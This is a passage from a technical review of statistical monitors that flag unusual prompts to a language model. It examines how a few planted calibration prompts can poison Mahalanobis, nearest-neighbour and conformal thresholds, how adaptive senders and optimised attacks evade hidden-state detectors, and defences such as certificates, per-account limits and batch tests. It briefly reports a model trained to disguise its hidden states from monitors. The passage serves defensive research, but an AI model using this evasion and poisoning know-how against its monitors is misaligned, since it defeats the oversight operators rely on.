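The same cap applies to the total squared distance in any number of dimensions, while the squared distances of normal prompts grow with the dimension. In one dimension, a 1% threshold for Gaussian data is a squared distance of about 6.6, and 13% of the set would have to sit at a very distant point to bring that point below the threshold. In 2,560 dimensions, the threshold is about 2,730, and 0.04% of the set, or two prompts in 5,000, is enough. These figures assume an accurate covariance estimate. With only 5,000 prompts to estimate it from, new normal prompts score about twice as high as they should, so the threshold rises and a single planted prompt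 could be enough.

| Method | Prompts that can shield an input | Other inputs they shield |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold, 999 calibration prompts, 1% target | 10 that score at least as high | Every input with a lower score |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 10 within the threshold distance | Inputs close to the planted prompts |
| Mahalanobis, 5,000 prompts of 2,560 numbers | 1 or 2 at the same point | Inputs that deviate mainly in the same direction |

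This sensitivity probably also explains why 20 harmless examples were enough to remove most of the false alarms in the Swahili test. The formula for the cap does not depend on whether the added conversations are harmless, so 20 planted conversations could remove most of the alarms for a family of attacks. This is an inference, since Feng and colleagues did not test poisoning, but it means that an operator who reduces false alarms by adding a few conversations is exposed to this attack unless someone checks the additions.

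### Vetting what enters the set

Contamination can grow by itself when a detector adds incoming data to its own collection without labels. Balachandran studied such detectors, including one kind that stores the inputs that look most anomalous and compares new inputs with them. If a share ρ of the stored inputs is there by mistake, the next additions are mistaken with probability a + bρ. The share of mistakes then settles at a/(1 − b), or at 100% if a is at least 1 − b.

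In 96 combinations of data and encoder, b was always between 0.93 and 0.96. At b = 0.95, the feedback multiplies the original error rate by 20, so an error rate of 1% leads to a collection that is 20% wrong, and a rate of 5% eventually makes all of it wrong. When anomalies came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the data, these detectors lost an average of 0.163 in AUROC compared with frozen versions, and 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. Detectors that added normal-looking inputs to a collection of normal ones, which is closer to how a reference-set monitor works, lost only about 0.03.

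Balachandran proposes judging every addition against a frozen, clean set instead of the growing collection, so that earlier mistakes can't lead to more. In the tests, at most 11.1% of the protected collection was wrong, compared with over 90% without protection. The proof holds even against an adversary who knows the frozen set and the code.

That guarantee doesn't carry over to a growing reference set. It depends on the mistaken additions to Balachandran's collection of anomalies being normal inputs, whose appearance an adversary doesn't control, whereas the sender of an attack can make it resemble the frozen set and so get it added to the reference set. The false-alarm guarantee does carry over if the score and the calibration set are both frozen and clean, because nothing a sender plants later can then change the threshold.

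Some vetting has to use labels. Suppose 1% of traffic consists of attacks that score exactly like the most unusual 1% of normal prompts. Together, the two groups make up 1.99% of traffic. Traffic with no attacks could produce the same scores if customers had started asking stranger questions. Only a person, or a check that uses other information, can distinguish the two cases. A rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike. To keep false alarms at 1% in the harmless case, it can flag only about half of that 1.99%, so it catches about half of the attacks in the other. Balachandran proves the general limit on recall, α / [π + α(1 − π)], where α is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of attacks.

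### Limiting each source's share

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can shift a continually updated detector by planting inputs. The detector flags anything farther than a fixed radius from the average of its stored inputs, and it learns only from inputs it accepts. A planted input must therefore lie within that radius of the current average, and it moves the average most when it lies at the edge, in the direction the attacker wants.

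| Update rule | Largest shift of the centre, in radii |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | ln(1 + i/n) |
| Keep a window of n inputs, with only planted inputs arriving | i/n |
| Keep a window, with a share ν of arriving inputs planted | ν/(1 − ν) on average, however long the attack lasts |

An attacker needs about 19n planted inputs to move the centre by three radii if the detector keeps every input, but only 3n if it uses a window. The window therefore lets the detector adapt to drift but makes it much easier to poison. The last row is the most useful to a defender because it gives a limit that holds however long the attack lasts. A sender who supplies 5% of the stored inputs can't expect to move the centre by more than about 0.053 radii.

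Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. An attacker would have needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. They recommend collecting new data for a period such as a day, measuring the false-alarm rate, and suspending updates if the rate exceeds a limit. A rise in false alarms can reveal poisoning because moving the centre towards an attack also moves it away from some normal traffic.

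The tax service could apply the same idea by limiting how many stored questions may come from one customer. With k = 10, a limit of one question per customer would force ten accounts to cooperate to shield an input. The easier it is to open an account, the less this limit protects. The bound of ν/(1 − ν) assumes a fixed radius and plain distance, so it does not cover a Mahalanobis monitor that re-estimates its covariance. One or two prompts may be enough to poison such a monitor.

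### Robust means and covariances

Robust statistics offers estimates that a minority of the data can't move far. In one dimension, the simplest approach is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. In the example with 1% of the set at δ = 20, the median moves by about 0.01, and the squared distance of the planted point stays close to 400 instead of falling to 79.

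The statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed the minimum covariance determinant in the 1980s for data with many dimensions. It searches for the half of the data whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and estimates the mean and covariance from that half. In principle it can withstand contamination of almost 50%. But half of the tax service's 5,000 questions is 2,500, fewer than the 2,560 dimensions of a hidden state, so the determinant is zero for every half and there is no basis for choosing one. The service would have to project the vectors to fewer dimensions first or use a version of the method with shrinkage.

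A robust estimate also leaves out small groups of genuine users. It would treat twenty harmless Swahili conversations among 40,000 as contamination, so adding them would no longer stop the false alarms. The operator could instead vet the Swahili conversations and give them their own centre, as the Mahalanobis score with several classes allows. This makes the exception explicit, and it leaves the covariance for everyone else unchanged if the operator estimates it without those conversations.

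### Partitions and certificates

A certificate is a proof that an attacker who alters a limited number of data points can't change a particular decision. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, obtain certificates by dividing the calibration data into parts. They use a fixed function of each input to assign it to a part, so adding one input affects only one part. They compute a separate threshold from each part, and each threshold provides one vote on the decision. If a decision has more than r votes beyond the number it needs, r planted inputs can't reverse it.

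A test on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts and a 10% error target. The method outputs a set of plausible labels for each image. With four poisoned calibration images, it could certify for over 93% of the test images that no label would disappear from the set. With 15, it could certify for over 87% that no label would be added.

The method is less promising for anomaly flags. At a 1% target, each part needs at least 99 prompts, so the tax service could have ten parts. The voting rule of Scholten and Günnemann would flag a prompt once two of the ten parts did. But that rule assumes the votes are independent, and they aren't, because every part is used to score the same prompt. A normal prompt unusual enough to outscore one part has a good chance of outscoring another. With continuous scores, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.9%.

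Requiring five votes would bring the rate below 1%, and a prompt flagged by all ten parts would then stay flagged with up to five planted calibration prompts. A single threshold based on all 999 prompts tolerates more planted prompts and needs no voting. A prompt that outscores the whole set stays flagged with up to nine planted prompts, because each one can lower its rank by only one place.

Partitioning may be more useful for fitting the score, where a single planted prompt can do more damage. The service could split its reference set into ten parts, fit a separate Mahalanobis score to each, convert the scores to p-values and flag a prompt if at least six p-values fall below a threshold. A planted prompt would then distort only one of the ten scores. However, each part would have only 500 prompts for fitting a score in 2,560 dimensions.

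Certificates are also harder to obtain at this stage. When Scholten and Günnemann divided the training data for their image classifiers into 100 parts and allowed four poisoned examples, they could guarantee for only about 34% of test images that no label would disappear from the prediction set.

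## What is guaranteed when senders adapt

A conformal threshold limits how often a monitor flags normal prompts, as long as new normal prompts are exchangeable with the calibration set. This limit does not mean the monitor is reliable against attackers.

That condition can fail before anyone attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, then measured the rate on harmless prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. MTK, the rank-based detector of Zhang and colleagues, flagged 12% to 27% of these prompts, depending on the underlying model. With 200 calibration prompts, chance would usually move the rate by only a point or two. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but it also showed that a detector with a high AUROC can miss most attacks of a particular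 kind.

Honest users adapt too. A customer whose bitcoin question is blocked may reword it or leave out the unusual detail, and customers who hear about such blocks may do so from the start. The monitor then changes the normal traffic it was calibrated on. If most customers learn to write in ways that pass, false alarms fall. A threshold reset on the new traffic will be lower, so the monitor becomes more likely to flag the customers who haven't learned to write this way.

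The conformal guarantee covers normal prompts, but not attacks. Its proof relies on a new normal prompt being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration prompts. A strategic sender chooses a prompt because it will rank as ordinary, so the proof doesn't apply, and calibration doesn't limit the share of attacks that the monitor misses.

### A ceiling on recall

There is a limit in the other direction, which follows from the same argument as the bound on drift. Let F be the event that a score exceeds the threshold. Its probability is the false-alarm rate for normal prompts and the recall for attacks, and these can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two score distributions:

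recall = P_attack(F) ≤ P_normal(F) + TV ≤ α + TV.

P_normal(F) may be somewhat above α for an individual calibration set, but the bound holds on average over calibration sets if the attacks don't depend on the set.

The bound also holds for the distance between the distributions of the prompts themselves. This distance is at least as large as the one between the score distributions, because computing a score can only discard information. If the distance between the prompt distributions is 0.05, no monitor that evaluates prompts one at a time with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch more than 6% of the attacks, whatever vectors or formula it uses. If a sender's prompts have the same distribution as normal ones, such a monitor's recall is at most 1%.

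A large distance does not guarantee high recall. The harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, for example, differed from safe prompts mainly by scoring lower. Even when attacks score higher, recall can be well below the ceiling. The monitor from the first section has 50% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its scores follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is about 0.76, which puts the ceiling at 77%. If senders halve the gap between the averages, the ceiling falls to 45% and actual recall falls to 12%.

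Detection therefore depends on how close a prompt can come to normal traffic and still do harm, which nobody has measured in general. The distance may be close to zero for a harmful request in ordinary words. But overcoming a refusal, or copying a model with thousands of queries across the topics it covers, may force the sender to depart detectably from normal traffic.

### Repeated attempts

A sender can try more than once. If a monitor has a recall of 95% and the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches all of 20 attempts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the sender has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Even at 99% recall, that chance is 18%.

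But the sender is almost certain to trigger at least one flag. The chance that all 20 attempts pass unnoticed is 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶, and on average the monitor flags 19 of them. Real attempts are rarely independent. Near-copies tend to pass or fail together, which makes repetition less useful. A sender who learns from each refusal, however, may do better than the formula predicts.

An operator can count the flags on each account and, for example, suspend the account after three. At 95% recall, a sender has about a 14% chance of getting a prompt through before the third flag. If each normal prompt has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who sends 20 prompts has only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. Suspending after one flag would be much harsher, since a customer who sends 200 prompts has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms also cluster,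 because a customer who writes in an unfamiliar language or keeps rewording the bitcoin question may set off several in a row. It is therefore better to use the count to select accounts for human review than to suspend them automatically.

Counting by account also fails if the sender uses a new account for each attempt. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that connects related activity across accounts. A language model first scores how suspicious each request is. The monitor then embeds the request and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests from all users. When a request looks suspicious, or its cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, another call to a language model examines the related requests together. The monitor uses the embeddings to find related requests rather than to measure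 how unusual each one is.

The researchers simulated cyberattacks split across accounts and hid them in normal traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten normal conversations for each harmful one, a monitor with memory caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of normal conversations. A monitor without memory caught 75% of attacks while refusing 2.7% of normal conversations. With 100 normal conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 66% of attacks with memory and 55% without, refusing about 1.5% of normal conversations in both cases. At that rate, it would refuse about 400 normal conversations in a stream with 272 harmful ones.

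Six people with full access to the system then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. As related activity accumulated, the monitor became more likely to flag their requests. This happened even with ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. Brown and colleagues caution that a sender who disguises the fragments thoroughly can still hide the connection between them.

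### Attacks aimed at the monitor

In December 2024, Bailey and colleagues showed that optimising against hidden-state monitors, including Gaussian monitors that use Mahalanobis distance, can defeat them, as Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield*. High recall on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of high recall against a sender who knows the monitor.

Later results are similar, with some exceptions. Zhang and colleagues tested four detectors, each against an attack tailored to it. One of them, HiddenDetect, compares hidden states with a direction associated with refusal, and its recall fell almost to zero.

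*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) reports a better result for SafetyNet, which combines a Mahalanobis score with other detectors. SafetyNet's accuracy averaged 89.8% under attempts to evade it, while the comparison methods fell below 10%. Evading one detector tended to make the model's activity more visible to another. But in these tests the model learned to disguise its hidden states, which is a different threat from a sender who can change only the prompt. Accuracy below 10% would be worse than guessing on a balanced test, so the figures may count only harmful cases and leave out false alarms.

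Defenders can add examples of a new attack to the reference data, but this may weaken the monitor against other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed which examples a detector stored, better coverage of one family of attacks sometimes reduced coverage of others.

### Certificates for bounded changes

Another response is to prove that small changes to an input can't reverse the decision. Gendler and colleagues did this for conformal prediction in 2022, after showing that the ordinary method misses its target on adversarial inputs. Their method first smooths the score. In the notation of *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), the smoothed score is

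S̃(x) = Φ⁻¹(E[S(x + δ)]),

where S is a score between 0 and 1, δ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to its position on a standard bell curve. Averaging over the noise removes sharp jumps. If someone moves x by a distance of at most ε, S̃ can change by at most ε/σ.

For classifiers that output a set of plausible labels, Gendler and colleagues raised the threshold by ε/σ to keep the correct label in the set when the input is altered. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) sets out the argument in two steps. First, the ordinary guarantee covers the unaltered input. Second, if the ordinary threshold covers an input, the adjusted threshold covers every altered version of it.

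To keep a slightly altered attack from escaping a prompt monitor, the operator has to lower the threshold by ε/σ. The monitor then flags every slightly altered version of any input that it would have flagged at the old threshold. Raising the threshold would instead ensure that a normal prompt still passes after someone alters it slightly, which does not help catch attacks.

Lowering the threshold adds false alarms. If the smoothed scores of normal prompts followed a standard bell curve, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate would be 2.33. Lowering it by 0.5 would raise the rate to 3.4%, and lowering it by 1 would raise it to 9.2%. An operator who keeps the rate at 1% gets a narrower certificate, which at ε/σ = 1 covers only attacks whose original version scores above 3.33. Neither choice guarantees a minimum recall, because an attack whose original version looked normal has no certificate.

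More smoothing reduces ε/σ but can blur the differences the monitor relies on. If an operator scaled kNNGuard's 384-number embeddings to length 1 and wanted to certify changes of 0.1 with ε/σ = 1, the noise would have a typical length of 0.1 × √384, or about 2, twice the length of the embedding.

Later research corrected a flaw in the original guarantee, but according to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected method often produces trivial prediction sets, which rule out no labels. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reduces the computation by using a single noisy copy of each input. Its guarantee depends on randomness that the adversary can't set in advance.

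The harder problem is defining a small change to a prompt. Gaussian noise suits images, where ε can limit how much the pixel values change. For binary data, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses noise that flips some entries between 0 and 1. An operator could similarly count changed words, but that count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "off" with "on" in "How do I keep my rental income off my return?" makes the question innocent. A complete paraphrase can keep the original intent without sharing any important words. A limit on how far the hidden state moves is easy to state, but the sender controls the text, and nobody knows how far a rewording can move the vector.

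Certificates exist for some changes to text. Erase-and-check, a defence that Derya and Sunar describe, tests shortened versions of a prompt as well as the whole. If the detector recognises a harmful request on its own, adding a string of characters can't hide it, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. Testing more versions raises the chance of a false alarm, and the certificate doesn't cover a fluent rewrite, because erasing parts of the rewrite doesn't recover the original request.

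### Measuring the refusal signal

Derya and Sunar's Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) measures something that a jailbreak has to change. Earlier research found that chat models' refusals depend largely on a single direction in their hidden states. A jailbreak needs to suppress the signal along this direction, but the prompt may then no longer resemble a harmless one.

RTV estimates the refusal direction at three layers of Llama 3 8B from the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden states of the last five tokens at each layer. This gives 15 numbers instead of thousands, so 100 prompts of each kind are enough to estimate a covariance matrix with shrinkage. RTV's score is the smaller of the new prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the harmless and harmful groups.

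A high score therefore means that a prompt resembles neither group. An undisguised harmful request resembles the harmful group and passes, presumably because the model can refuse it without help. RTV detects jailbreaks rather than harm, and flagging an undisguised harmful request counts as a false alarm.

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 jailbreaks designed to evade JBShield, an earlier detector. RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught all of them at a 5% false-alarm rate and 81% at a 1% rate. The 81% figure is uncertain because the test had only 200 prompts that should pass, so a 1% false-alarm rate means two prompts. The table compares the detectors on these jailbreaks and on nine standard attacks with 50 prompts each. RTV's threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

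| Attack | Detected by JBShield | Detected by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to evade JBShield | About 0% | 100% |
| PAIR (fluent rewrites by another model) | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| Jailbreaks collected from real use | 91% | 96% |
| Five others | 97–100% | 100% |

JBShield needs 30 examples of each kind of attack, while RTV needs none. RTV does worst on fluent rewrites, which resemble harmless prompts even in its 15 numbers. It scores perfectly on several kinds of attack, including requests translated into Zulu and requests encoded as strings of characters. However, the test had no harmless prompts in either form, so RTV might have flagged those too.

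Derya and Sunar also tested attackers who knew every detail of RTV. The strongest attack produced a harmful answer without detection for 7% of prompts, compared with 53% for the best attack on JBShield, and needed about 13 times as many search steps. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 7% rate is about 3% to 14%. Derya and Sunar think the conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless protects RTV. The successful attacks ended early, which suggests that the conflict is weak for certain requests and that longer searches would not help much with the rest.

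This is encouraging evidence that one kind of attack can't come arbitrarily close to normal, but it comes from one model and from attackers who could only add text. HiddenDetect, which also relies on a refusal signal, failed. Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand the stronger attacks of Bailey and colleagues, which can alter a model's input vectors directly. The calibration prompts came from the same collections as the harmless and harmful test prompts, so the false-alarm rate on real traffic could be much higher, as it was for MTK.

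### Testing batches of prompts

The ceiling on recall is less restrictive when a monitor judges many prompts together. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of normal prompts and only 3% of a sender's prompts. One flag is weak evidence, but in 1,500 prompts the expected number of flags is 15 for normal traffic and 45 for the sender. Normal traffic would rarely produce 45 flags by chance. Mixing the sender's prompts with other people's weakens the signal. If the sender's prompts make up 5% of the 1,500, the expected number of flags is 16.5, which is easily within the normal range.

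A two-sample test compares whole distributions instead of counting flags. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies such a test to hidden states. The test needs only an attack-free reference set. It gives each new batch an anomaly score and identifies the features that distinguish the batch from the reference set. It detected a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. The jailbreaks formed two groups, direct prompts and prompts with added scaffolding. Each group differed from normal prompts in its own direction, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so detectors like RTV that depend on a single refusal direction may miss some jailbreaks.

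*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports a similar test for model extraction, in which someone sends a model many queries in order to train a copy. Individual queries look ordinary, and scoring them one at a time with the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.70.

Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It embeds the queries and measures the similarity of two vectors as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

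MMD² = average k within the new batch + average k within a reference batch − 2 × average k between the batches.

If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The researchers compared each window of 1,500 queries with 20 reference batches and averaged the results. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between normal batches. The table shows the share of windows flagged, averaged over fourteen pairings of attack and normal queries.

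| Attacker's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis, adapted to windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |

A 95th-percentile threshold would usually flag about 5% of normal windows. The rate was probably lower because the threshold came from single comparisons, while each window's score was an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less.

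Batch tests need the large window. On five of the pairings, recall at a 5% attacker share fell from 74% to 1% when the window shrank from 1,500 queries to 100. The tax service gets 200 questions a day, so it would take more than a week to fill the larger window, and a flag wouldn't identify which prompts caused it. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, most windows contain none. Batch tests therefore suit sustained campaigns rather than single harmful requests.

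Liu and colleagues also let the attacker adapt in an experiment on copying a classifier of film reviews. At a 5% share, choosing queries that looked more normal reduced recall from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Guessing gives about 50%, so the attacker lost about a third of the gain over guessing, though the researchers note that a stronger attacker might lose less. At shares of 10% or more, the detection test still caught every window.

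This test is especially vulnerable to contamination of the reference set. When 5% of the reference queries were attacks, the monitor flagged 63% of clean windows but only 0.3% of windows with the same share of attacks, because those windows matched the reference best.

Harmless changes, such as the rush before a filing deadline, can also trigger a batch test. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) proposes comparing outlier scores to check whether a new batch contains substantially more outliers than the reference, rather than whether the two differ at all. This test would not flag the deadline rush if the questions were familiar, but it would also miss a campaign whose prompts have ordinary outlier scores.

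The choice of statistic determines which changes remain hidden. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, studied tests based on moments, such as the mean (degree 1) and covariance (degree 2). If all the data lie between −1 and 1, detecting a feature of width ε that contains a share f of the points requires moments of degree at least

ln(1/f) / (2ε).

For 5% of the prompts and a width of 0.1, the minimum is about 15, so a small cluster can leave the mean and covariance almost unchanged. The bound doesn't apply to MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which is not a polynomial test. In Kaleche's experiments, MMD worked best when σ was close to the width of the change, with a median ratio of 1.12.

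Kaleche then simulated an adversary optimised against the mean, the covariance, nearest-neighbour distances and a fourth-degree moment. It evaded all four, and only MMD with a suitable σ detected the change. But the adversary was not optimised against MMD, so the result does not show that MMD would detect an adversary that was.
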